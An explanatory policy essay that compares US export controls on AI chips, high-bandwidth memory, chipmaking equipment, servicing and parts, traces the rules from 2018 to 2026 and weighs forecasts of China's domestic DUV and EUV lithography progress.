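# Ranking AI chip and equipment export controls by their importance in US policy

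## What the controls cover and what it means to rank them

US export controls on AI hardware forbid companies to send certain chips, machines, software and components to China without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a branch of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. They cover AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, which train and run AI models; the equipment used to make those chips; the memory that feeds them data; and some of the software used to design them. Since November 2026 they also cover data centres outside China that rent chips to Chinese companies. BIS's press release for one large extension of the rules, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), says the objectives are to slow China's development of advanced AI with military uses and to impair its efforts to build its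 own chip industry.

Those objectives can lead to different rankings. Someone who cares mainly about the Chinese chip industry may think the machines decisive and see little harm in selling finished chips, while someone more concerned with China's compute, its total processing capacity for AI, may think the opposite. There seems to be no official ranked list. The rankings come from speeches, testimony, bills, think-tank papers and licensing decisions, and the people who hold them often mean different things by "important".

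### From design software to the remote user

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counted more than 1,000 steps in the supply chains for advanced chips. Engineers first lay out a chip's circuits with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which needs a model of the factory process that will make the chip. Khan reported that US firms held 96 percent of the EDA market and were the only ones selling tools that could fully design an advanced chip.

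The controls also cover the machines used to make chips. Lithography tools use light to print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer, and other tools deposit material, etch it away, implant ions or inspect the result. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of lithography tools that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), while ASML and Japan's Nikon both make the older immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) tools. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment. The machines have their own supply chains, so governments can also withhold critical parts, such as the light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers in an EUV tool.

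A chip factory, or fab, needs tools and a steady supply of consumables such as photoresists, which are light-sensitive chemicals. The industry grades fabs by "node", a label in nanometres, and each step to a smaller node roughly doubles transistor density. TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel were long the only companies making the most advanced chips. SMIC, China's top chipmaker, reached 7 nm without EUV by splitting each complex pattern into several simpler DUV exposures.

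An AI chip also needs memory that can keep pace with its processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on one another and packaged beside the processor to form the finished AI chip. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), HBM transfers 3.35 terabytes a second, more than 130 times the 25 gigabytes a second of conventional memory. SK Hynix held 53 percent of the HBM market in 2023, Samsung 38 percent and Micron the remaining 9. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, estimates that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

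Operators then install the chips in data centres, as many as 100,000 to a site by the end of 2024, and sell access to customers who may never touch the hardware. Khan pointed out in 2021 that a Chinese entity could set up a shell company in the United States and rent computing power there anonymously, without any export taking place. Chinese companies could still reach restricted chips remotely until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a new rule in November 2026, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to align remote access with the existing limits on physical shipment. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter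 now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

### The legal instruments

The simplest control is the item list. BIS describes a product by its technical properties, and exporting anything that fits the description to certain destinations requires a licence. For example, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has required a licence since December 2024 if it moves more than 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package. This is a countrywide control because it covers every buyer in China, and it also covers Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere.

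The Entity List names companies that the government regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them, even with goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one. The government added the memory maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018. A listing applies only to the companies named, so it does not cover unlisted affiliates or newly founded firms.

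End-use rules restrict items according to what the buyer will do with them. They matter most for equipment used for both old and new nodes, because BIS cannot separate those uses by technical description. The October 2022 rules bar US firms from knowingly supplying almost anything to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, but a fab that makes older ones can keep buying. That distinction could be hard to draw. According to CSIS, an overhead track at SMIC carried wafers between an advanced fab and an older one, so the two worked as a single factory. In December 2024 BIS told exporters to treat such a physical link as a red flag.

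A foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the first Trump administration used one to stop TSMC, whose fabs relied on American machines, from making chips for Huawei. The 2024 version goes much further and can cover a foreign-made machine that contains even one chip made with US equipment. Japanese and Dutch firms that export from home under equivalent national controls are exempt.

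All of these controls only require exporters to apply for a licence. Whether they get one depends on the licence review policy, so the same item on the same list can be nearly unobtainable or freely on sale. For Jinhua and for advanced HBM, the policy is a "presumption of denial", which in practice is close to a ban. Khan observed that when officers decided case by case, they typically approved applications and the control had little effect.

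### The rules from 2018 to early 2025

The early actions targeted single companies and single machines. On 30 October 2018 the Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List. The Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) justifies this partly on commercial grounds, stating that the company's new memory capacity threatened the long-term viability of US firms that supply the military. In 2019 the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV tools to China, which in Khan's assessment limited Chinese fabs to the 7 nm node. The Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List the same year.

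On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to countrywide rules. BIS said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that the rules were meant to restrict China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips". One part covered advanced chips and supercomputers, and the other covered chipmaking equipment and its uses.

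Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips that fell just under the limit on how fast chips may exchange data. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped that limit, tightened the rest of the performance test and extended chip restrictions to 43 more countries. Its companion equipment rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), lengthened the list of controlled machines and brought certain lithography tools under US law if they contained any American content. After American diplomacy, the Netherlands agreed to restrict its more advanced DUV machines.

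Chinese chip designers were still getting HBM on its own, and US toolmakers could still serve Chinese fabs from plants abroad. On 2 December 2024, BIS acted on both: it controlled HBM, 24 types of equipment and 3 types of software, made 140 additions to the Entity List, and widened the foreign direct product rules.

The outgoing Biden administration then turned to third countries with its AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries could trade in advanced chips without licences; most other countries faced a cap on total computing power; and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule never took practical effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission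 of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that the new administration would not enforce it. Most of its text remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it.

### What "important" can mean

A control's importance can mean the **compute withheld**, which is the additional processing capacity China would have without that control. This can partly be counted for finished chips, but for chipmaking machines it requires estimating how many more chips China would have made. CSIS reports that SMIC once expected to produce hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month but was still in the low tens of thousands at the end of 2024. CSIS attributes much of the shortfall to the controls, but nobody can observe what SMIC would have produced without them.

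How long a control takes to have an effect varies sharply by layer. Blocking Nvidia's chip shipments leaves data centres with fewer chips within months. Blocking a toolmaker's shipments limits a fab's future expansion, but the machines already inside keep running, in Khan's view for years before they fall into disrepair. Photoresists fall in between because a fab uses them up. Advance warning adds to the delay by giving buyers time to stockpile. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that controls on HBM were likely, and by early August Chinese firms were stockpiling it, four months before the rule.

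**Durability against substitution** is how long a control keeps working before Chinese suppliers can replace the foreign product. This is why analysts talk about chokepoints, which are inputs that few suppliers make and that China cannot soon make itself. Khan estimated in 2021 that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV tools, and thought it had better prospects in equipment other than lithography.

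The argument that chipmaking machines are easy to control has weakened on **enforceability**. The machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the vendor's engineers, and Khan knew of no case of diversion inside China. When a commenter on its rules raised the danger of resale, BIS likewise pointed to vendors' on-site staff. But industry sources later told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had kept acquiring US equipment through shell companies. Chips are even easier to move, and the news site The Information found at least eight smuggling networks, each with transactions above $100 million. BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports.

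The **cost to US and allied firms** starts with lost sales. In Khan's 2021 figures, China accounted for 29 percent of Applied Materials' revenue, 24 percent of Nvidia's and 15 percent of ASML's. Firms can also lose future sales. Many that commented on the 2022 rules warned BIS that foreign customers would "design out" American parts to escape US jurisdiction.

The **risk of retaliation** also matters. In 2021, Khan wrote that China had not substantially restricted exports in response to chip controls, and judged the danger from a gallium embargo to be moderate. In December 2024, China responded to the new US rules by banning, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Retaliation can undo a control that otherwise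 looks strong. American firms dominate the EDA market, and in 2025 BIS told EDA companies that they needed licences for Chinese sales. It dropped the requirement in July, after China had agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US companies.

### The same facts, two rankings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two officials accept the same forecast. A ban on chips would withhold 100 units of compute a year for four years and then, as Chinese production grew, only 20 a year. A ban on machines would withhold 10 units a year for four years and 100 a year after that. If the officials rank the bans by total compute withheld, one looking four years ahead would put the chip ban first (400 units to 40), and one looking ten years ahead would put the machine ban first (640 to 520). The machine ban's total overtakes the chip ban's midway through the ninth year.

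An official who expects the decisive advances in AI within four years will rank chip controls first, while one who has a long industrial rivalry in mind will rank equipment controls first. They can disagree without either being mistaken about chips, equipment or China, so further research on those subjects would not settle their disagreement. Whether to withhold less compute in return for more revenue at Nvidia is also a matter of preference.

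The example oversimplifies by treating the two bans as independent. The chip ban's effect fades in year five only because Chinese fabs have by then obtained the machines they need to expand. Withholding the machines would make that effect last longer. CSIS argues that it makes little sense to refuse to sell China chips while selling it the equipment to make them. Part of each control's value therefore comes from having both, and any ranking has to credit that part to one control or the other.

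### Keeping a control and adding one

Which control matters most also depends on the baseline. Importance can be measured by how much China would gain if Washington lifted an existing control and left everything else in place, or by how much China would lose if Washington took the next available step. The most important control may differ between the two measures.

EUV lithography is the clearest example of a control whose rank depends on whether the list covers existing controls or new proposals. China has gone without EUV machines since 2019, and allowing their sale would remove its main obstacle to advanced chip production. But the US and its allies have almost nothing left to tighten on the machines themselves, so EUV may rank first among existing controls and near the bottom of a list of new proposals. Immersion DUV may rank higher among new proposals than among existing controls, because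 the US threshold of December 2024 covered only machines that performed at least as well as ASML's NXT:2000i. Memory controls also left room for tightening. The older HBM2 remained legal to sell under strict conditions, and CXMT, the Chinese firm leading the effort to make HBM domestically, was still not on the Entity List when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the gaps in September 2025.

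Much of the public argument treats these questions as one. A witness who calls equipment "the most important control" may be defending the EUV denial or asking for a wider DUV ban, and evidence for either position is weak evidence for the other.

### An early ordering: the 2021 brief

Khan's brief was an early attempt to compare the options systematically. It sorts them under three goals, arranged as a decision tree. The first goal is to slow the growth of China's fabs. If that fails, the second is to slow China's progress in chip design. If either succeeds, the third is to control selected uses of the chips that China must then import.

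| Goal | Option | What to withhold | Khan's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow China's fabs | 1A | Lithography tools only | Simple and precise, but needs Dutch and Japanese consent |
| | 1B | Other chokepoint tools | Fallback if the Dutch refuse; more complex, perhaps shorter-lived |
| | 1C | Both groups of tools | Insurance in case China masters one of them |
| | 2 | Photomasks, photoresists, mask-making tools | Easy to target by node; photoresists run out |
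| | 3 | EDA support for Chinese fabs | A fab is unusable without matching design software |
| Slow Chinese chip design | 4A, 4B | EDA software and design licences for Chinese designers | Backup only: hurts US firms, and users can pirate software |
| | 5 | Process design kits from leading fabs | Little revenue at risk |
| Control access to chips | 6A–6C | Chips, by place of manufacture, by tools and software, or by design content | For dangerous users and uses only |
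| | 7 | Designs for chips made in China | Needed if China has fabs but cannot design |
| | 8 | Large cloud computing purchases | Closes a back door |

Khan put fabs first because the inputs were hard to replace and because the cost to allied industry looked temporary. Khan argued that world demand for chips does not depend on where the fabs are, so if China cannot build advanced fabs, other countries will build the same capacity to serve Chinese customers and will buy the same tools. Toolmakers would lose revenue during the move and recover it afterwards. Chip sellers would not recover their lost revenue, because the controls would cut them off from the Chinese customers who buy the chips. Khan therefore warned that broad chip controls could do the US industry severe and irreparable harm, and wanted exports for peaceful commercial use to continue.

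The favoured option still required choosing a cut-off. Khan projected that the Chinese equipment market closed off in 2021 would be worth $7.5 billion with a cut-off at 28 nm, $1.1 billion at 16 nm, and nothing at 5 nm, because China had no 5 nm fabs. A 5 nm cut-off would also have done little to limit China's capacity, so Khan preferred 28 nm or 16 nm.

Chips come last in this sequence, but controlling their use was the purpose of the earlier steps. China's dependence on imports would give the United States and its allies leverage over its military and surveillance projects. The aim was not to deny China compute across the board, and none of the options covers high-bandwidth memory, which became a separate target only in 2024.

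US policy took a different course in October 2022, when new rules restricted China's access to both advanced chips and the tools to make them on the same day. CSIS describes the logic of the rules in nearly the reverse order: chips, then the software and machinery to produce them, then the parts for the machinery. Restricting chips also weakened Khan's case on cost, because toolmakers recover their sales only if fabs elsewhere expand to supply China, and US law now blocked those fabs from supplying the most advanced AI chips.

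## The case for putting chipmaking equipment first

Khan's 2021 ranking, which puts chipmaking equipment ahead of chips, still has prominent supporters. In June 2025 David Sacks, who then ran AI and cryptocurrency policy at the White House, wrote on X that the restriction on EUV sales to China was the "single most important export control" the United States had on semiconductors, as Ayyub reported for Reuters. Sacks added that keeping it was paramount.

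Two witnesses went further at a House hearing that November. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, called equipment controls as a whole the "single most decisive leverage point" in the technology competition with China. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, was more tentative. He said the government had tried to deny China advanced AI chips but had failed to deny it "something perhaps even more important", the machines that make them. Ball had helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which also recommends tighter equipment controls.

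Sacks was defending an existing control, whereas McGuire and Ball were ranking equipment controls as a whole, mostly to argue for more of them. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party did the same in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), after spending 11 months gathering sales data from the five largest toolmakers. Its findings are the main evidence for putting equipment first, and McGuire endorsed all nine of its recommendations.

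Advocates of putting equipment first generally argue that a ban on selling AI chips to China works only while China cannot make comparable chips. To make them, a Chinese fab needs machines from five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and those machines are harder for China to copy than anything else in the supply chain. In their view, control of the machines therefore determines how long the chip ban will remain effective.

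### Why the chip ban depends on the machines

McGuire told Congress that the US ability to regulate AI chip exports is "contingent on China not being able to make those chips itself". This seems right in the long run. If Huawei could match Nvidia in the number and quality of its chips, a US ban would cost Nvidia sales without limiting China's compute. But Chinese output would have to catch up in both before the ban became worthless, and it is far behind in both. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, China will make only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips in 2026 as US companies.

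Equipment controls also depend on chip controls to be effective. If Chinese AI companies could buy Nvidia's best chips freely, they would need SMIC's much less, and withholding machines from SMIC would do little to limit their compute. McGuire accepts part of this, saying that the controls on AI chips would keep China short of compute even as its own production grew. The argument therefore supports putting equipment first only in the long term.

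### Five firms in three countries

McGuire estimated that ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together held 80 to 85 percent of the world equipment market, and 100 percent of the market for advanced lithography, etching and deposition tools. Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market rose from 1.3 percent in 2020 to 3.2 percent in 2023, and their share of the Chinese market rose from 6 to 14 percent. McGuire estimated that a fab equipped only with Chinese tools could probably make 90 nm chips, which first went on sale in 2004 and are nine generations behind the leading edge.

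At least one of McGuire's figures looks too high. He testified that the five firms hold the entire market for metrology and inspection tools, which measure wafers and find defects. But Chinese suppliers provided 25 percent of the metrology equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, according to the Chinese industry association's count in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Both figures can be right only if McGuire meant the most advanced metrology tools, since the association's figure includes fabs that make older types of chips.

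A chip designer can also avoid the equipment controls by having a fab outside China make its chips. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, described how Huawei had obtained thousands of leading-edge wafers from TSMC through the companies Bitmain and Sophgo. Equipment controls on China don't prevent this. Preventing it requires checks on who is ordering chips from TSMC, which belong with the chip controls.

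The controls are possible because chipmaking equipment production is concentrated in three countries, but this also lets any one of their governments weaken them. The Dutch and Japanese lists of tools barred from all of China match the American one. However, US companies cannot sell even ordinary tools to China's most advanced fabs, while Dutch and Japanese companies mostly can. Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to restricted Chinese buyers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. The foreign direct product rule of December 2024 did not close this gap because it exempts exports from both countries.

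### How lithography machines print a chip

EUV and immersion DUV get more attention in these rankings than other machines because lithography sets the size of what a fab can print. The smallest half-pitch, meaning half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, follows a formula that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

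The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

An immersion DUV machine focuses light with a wavelength of 193 nm through lenses and a thin layer of very pure water, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The smallest possible half-pitch is about 36 nm, so lines must be at least about 72 nm apart from centre to centre. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so even with a numerical aperture of 0.33, the theoretical limit on half-pitch is about 10 nm. ASML's first generation of EUV machines achieves 13 nm in practice.

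EUV light is extremely difficult to produce. McGuire describes a laser that fires 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, each a quarter of the width of a human hair, and turns them into a plasma that emits EUV. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of the Earth, its biggest bump would be less than two centimetres high. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and takes three Boeing 747s to transport. ASML spent 17 years and €6 billion commercialising the technology, according to IAPS.

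SMIC's newest process, N+3, shows how far a fab can go by splitting patterns among several DUV exposures. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports on a SemiAnalysis teardown of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made with N+3. The closest lines were 32.5 nm apart. Splitting them between two exposures would leave the lines in each 65 nm apart, below the 72 nm limit for a single exposure, so SMIC must need at least three exposures or an equivalent technique. One such technique uses extra deposition and etching steps to multiply the lines from a single exposure, which shifts much of the work from the lithography machine to other tools.

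Extra passes lower yield and take more time. As an invented example, suppose that each pass ruins 2 percent of the chips and that a chip has ten demanding layers. With one EUV pass per layer, 82 percent of the chips survive. With four DUV passes per layer, only 45 percent do, and if the passes are separate exposures, the machine also takes four times as long on those layers. SMIC does not publish its yields. In 2024 Patel and colleagues could cite only rumours that they were poor, particularly for the large processors that AI needs, since a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect.

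### The gap in process generations

By McGuire's count, China was two generations behind the leading chipmakers in 2019. By November 2025 it was three generations behind at its best node, and five behind at the best node it could produce without tight limits on capacity. The wider gap alone proves little about the controls, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel were advancing at the same time, but the point at which SMIC stalled is better evidence. SMIC shipped 7 nm chips in 2023, five years after TSMC. TSMC began using EUV commercially in 2019 and moved to 5 nm the following year. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines and has had to stay near 7 nm, the point at which its competitors switched to them.

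McGuire said in November 2025 that China's chipmaking had "stalled in sophistication", which by mid-2026 was a slight exaggeration. Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, reported that SMIC's N+3 process achieves about the same transistor density as TSMC's N6 without EUV. But N6 is a refinement of TSMC's 7 nm process, so this is progress within the same generation. Shilov also found that N+3 falls short of modern processes in performance and efficiency. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reached a similar conclusion, and James put the chip's density 38 percent below that of Intel's 18A. TSMC is now making 2 nm chips, so by McGuire's count China is three generations behind, the same as a year ago.

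The efficiency shortfall matters more for a data centre than for a phone because the same amount of compute needs more electricity and cooling. The shortfall does not prevent China from making AI chips. EUV denial has kept those chips inferior and expensive to make, but how many China can make depends largely on immersion DUV machines.

### The immersion DUV machines China has already bought

Ball testified that China depends on ASML's immersion DUV machines to make all of its AI chips, including Huawei's, and all of its high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch government stopped exports of the three most capable models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, in late 2023. The older NXT:1980i needed a licence only for certain advanced fabs, although it can also make 7 nm chips, at lower efficiency and yield. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

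The House Select Committee on the CCP calculated that China bought 26 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. McGuire put China's 2024 purchases at 90 machines, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. China imported about 180 machines from 2021 to 2024, about half of them in 2024.

Buyers said that many of these machines were for fabs making older chips. Neither the committee nor McGuire thinks exporters can rely on this once a machine is in China, and Ball said that fabs stockpile the machines or move them to advanced production lines. The committee would therefore restrict machines for the whole country instead of for named buyers. It also found that listing a buyer had sometimes restricted very little. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110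 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned. Under SMIC's listing, BIS was to presume denial only for equipment uniquely needed at 10 nm and below. The committee acknowledged that the approved exports may all have been for older nodes, but its point about fabs sharing machines applies to those too.

China's rush to buy has since eased. The country accounted for 41 percent of ASML's system sales in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025, and Tom's Hardware put the share at 20 percent for 2026. A ban on further sales would therefore withhold less than it would have two years ago, and most of the machines that matter for China's current AI chips are already in its fabs.

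### Servicing

This is why several people in the camp want to control maintenance as tightly as sales. A ban on servicing, unlike a ban on sales, affects machines a fab already has. Since 2022 US citizens and companies have needed a licence to service equipment at advanced Chinese fabs, and the American toolmakers have withdrawn their support. The Dutch and Japanese governments have mostly not imposed similar restrictions. McGuire said allied companies still had staff on site at advanced fabs, including some run by SMIC and Huawei, and the House Select Committee on the CCP noted that ASML has a repair centre in Beijing.

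McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML, but may be able to maintain its 7 nm production for the foreseeable future with ASML's help. Patel and colleagues estimated that a cutoff of both tools and service would leave existing fabs severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months. Khan had expected machines to last for years without support. Nobody has tested a cutoff on a large, established fab. Fujian Jinhua nearly went out of business after losing its American suppliers in 2018, but it was still starting up and had no experienced workforce to improvise repairs.

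The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would end servicing for five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC. Chinese fabs have had plenty of warning, and according to Tom's Hardware, some already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running. That makes an immediate collapse in production less likely, but output would probably still fall, because a 7 nm process that needs several perfectly aligned passes tolerates little drift in a machine's adjustment.

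McGuire also proposed a way to restrict servicing without new legislation. An existing rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone from servicing an item they know was part of an export violation. BIS could conclude that every advanced Chinese fab on its list has probably acquired equipment illegally, and then require anyone who works on the machines there to get a licence, whatever their nationality. The Dutch and Japanese governments might well object to having American law applied to their engineers, and McGuire would exempt any country that adopted equivalent restrictions.

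### Parts

The proposed controls furthest upstream are those on parts for chipmaking machines. ASML buys all of its critical optics from the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it would effectively have to cease business if that supply stopped for long. Chinese toolmakers also need such optics but have no equivalent supplier. Patel and colleagues observed in 2024 that US policy was strictest on AI chips, looser on machines and loosest on parts, which encouraged China to build its own equipment industry. Given toolmakers' dependence on parts, they wanted to reverse that order so that controls were tightest on parts, and thought that fewer than 100 parts would need to be covered.

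Their example was that the rules kept EUV machines out of China but did not restrict Zeiss's EUV optics. A private arrangement seems to have filled much of this gap. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) explains that ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else, and that the Zeiss unit that makes the optics works only for ASML. Still, Ball testified in late 2025 that American and allied companies could legally sell China some other parts for EUV machines.

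Most large Chinese toolmakers are on the US Entity List and cannot buy American parts. Japan, the other main supplier, has no equivalent restriction. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from more than one vendor, so a Chinese company that loses its American supplier can often switch to a Japanese one.

Parts are harder to control than whole machines, because a mirror or a laser is easier to hide than a machine the size of a bus. China's prototype EUV machine reportedly contains parts salvaged from old ASML equipment and others bought second-hand through chains of intermediaries. Smuggling on that scale can supply a laboratory, but the controls need to prevent a factory that builds dozens of machines a year, which would be much harder to supply this way.

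### Where the camp disagrees

| Who | What they rank highest | What they would tighten |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, 2025 | The EUV denial | Nothing new in the statement |
| McGuire, 2025 | Equipment controls as a whole | All DUV machines and all tools for 300 mm wafers, countrywide; allied servicing; allied parts |
| Ball, 2025 | Equipment, perhaps above chips | Immersion DUV, allied etch and deposition tools, and parts, by diplomacy first |
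| House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025 | Countrywide over entity-based controls | Older immersion DUV and all tools for 300 mm wafers; parts and consumables; use of Chinese tools in fabs that have allied ones |
| Patel and colleagues, 2024 | Parts, then machines, then chips | Critical parts; any tool with US content that goes to a restricted fab |

The proposal on 300 mm wafers would have the widest effect. All advanced chip production uses wafers of that diameter, so banning every tool that can handle them would cover all advanced equipment. But most fabs at 90 nm and below use them too, including those that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. McGuire considers this an advantage. In 2023 China made 34 percent of the world's mature chips, meaning those at 28 nm and older nodes, and McGuire cited a projection of 47 percent by 2027. Patel and colleagues thought it was too late to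 use equipment controls against China's mature production. Ball left the question to Congress. The 300 mm ban is largely a response to worry about that mature production, so someone who ranks equipment first because of AI has no particular reason to support it.

McGuire and Patel's team also differ over etching and deposition tools. McGuire names advanced American tools of both types, alongside EUV, as things China may need to produce 5 nm chips. Patel and colleagues divided the tools by how hard they are to make. They expected the Shanghai company AMEC to take the market for easier tools, such as those that etch insulating layers, whatever Washington did, and would have let Western companies keep competing there. For harder tools, they wanted the allies to act together. For example, only Lam and Tokyo Electron can make the very cold etching tools needed for the most advanced flash memory,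 so a ban on Lam alone would leave the Chinese market to Tokyo Electron.

Later sales figures support that distinction. Chinese companies supplied more than 40 percent of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, but only 18 percent of the lithography equipment, and most of the Chinese lithography equipment was for older chips and packaging. Across all types of equipment, the domestic share was 35 percent, up from about 10 percent three years earlier. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, overtook KLA to become the fifth largest in the world. These figures don't measure how many of the tools can do advanced work, but they make it hard to defend the general claim that China cannot copy chipmaking equipment. The claim remains strong for lithography. In March 2026, the heads of several leading Chinese chip companies, including Naura, called the country's tool industry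 "small, fragmented, and weak".

### Chinese immersion DUV in 2026

A 2015 government roadmap called for a Chinese immersion DUV machine by 2025. In July 2026 Reuters reported that a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun mass-producing such machines (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). "Mass production" here means about five machines in 2026 and a target of roughly 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the first five had already been delivered, whereas Potkin expected deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT later in the year.

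The machine reportedly prints 28 nm features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with several. Potkin's source said that it needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's models. Aishengna has published nothing about its speed or how accurately it aligns one exposure with the next, and both would determine whether a fab could use it for AI chips. SMIC had been testing an earlier Chinese machine since 2025, which the Financial Times compared to an ASML model from 2008. Even if Aishengna makes all 20 machines in 2027 and they are as productive as ASML's, they will amount to less than a quarter of what China bought from ASML in 2024.

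Forecasts of what comes next vary by several years. Low and colleagues, writing a month before the Aishengna news, used ASML's history as a guide. Thirty years passed between the first delivery of a DUV machine to a fab, by Nikon in 1988, and commercial 7 nm production with immersion DUV in 2018. They counted the same 30 years from 2002, when China's older lithography company SMEE was founded, to reach their earliest date of 2032, and their estimates cluster around 2035. Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion DUV machines between 2028 and 2031, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

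The forecasts differ partly because they cover different milestones. UBS was forecasting volume production of the machines, and a machine that works well at 28 nm might count. Low and colleagues required large-scale commercial use at 7 nm. Their method also counts from the founding of a company that never sold an immersion machine, so the resulting date is quite arbitrary. They said the most informative sign would be Chinese fabs using domestic machines to process real wafers. The deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are a step toward that and make the early 2030s look more plausible than the mid-2030s.

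This news weakens the case for ranking a wider DUV ban first, since the ban might work for only four or five years. Advocates could answer that it makes the ban more urgent, because every machine sold now helps China while its own are inadequate, and because Chinese engineers learn from foreign machines by running their own tools beside them. Either way, the news strengthens the case for controlling parts, because many of the Chinese machine's critical components still come from Japan and supplier delays have limited this year's output to about five.

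### Chinese EUV in 2026

A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype had been completed early that year in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, with Huawei coordinating the work. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer, and as of August 2026 there were still no reports that it had produced a chip. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people involved told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

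The power of the light source is one measure of how far China trails ASML in EUV lithography. ASML's production machines deliver roughly 600 watts, and a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a source that it described as 90 percent Chinese-made. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), it produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. All else equal, exposing a wafer at 15 watts would take 40 times as long as at 600. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) was also unconvinced by the publicity around the Chinese effort.

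The light source is also only one part of an EUV machine. ASML shipped its first experimental EUV tools in 2006, and chipmakers did not use the technology commercially until 2019. Low and colleagues added a similar gap of 12 to 14 years to the date of the Shenzhen prototype, which put commercial use in China at 2037 to 2039. UBS also expects no viable Chinese alternative within a decade. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. His forecast may not be much more optimistic than the others, since ASML's own machines were pre-commercial for 13 years.

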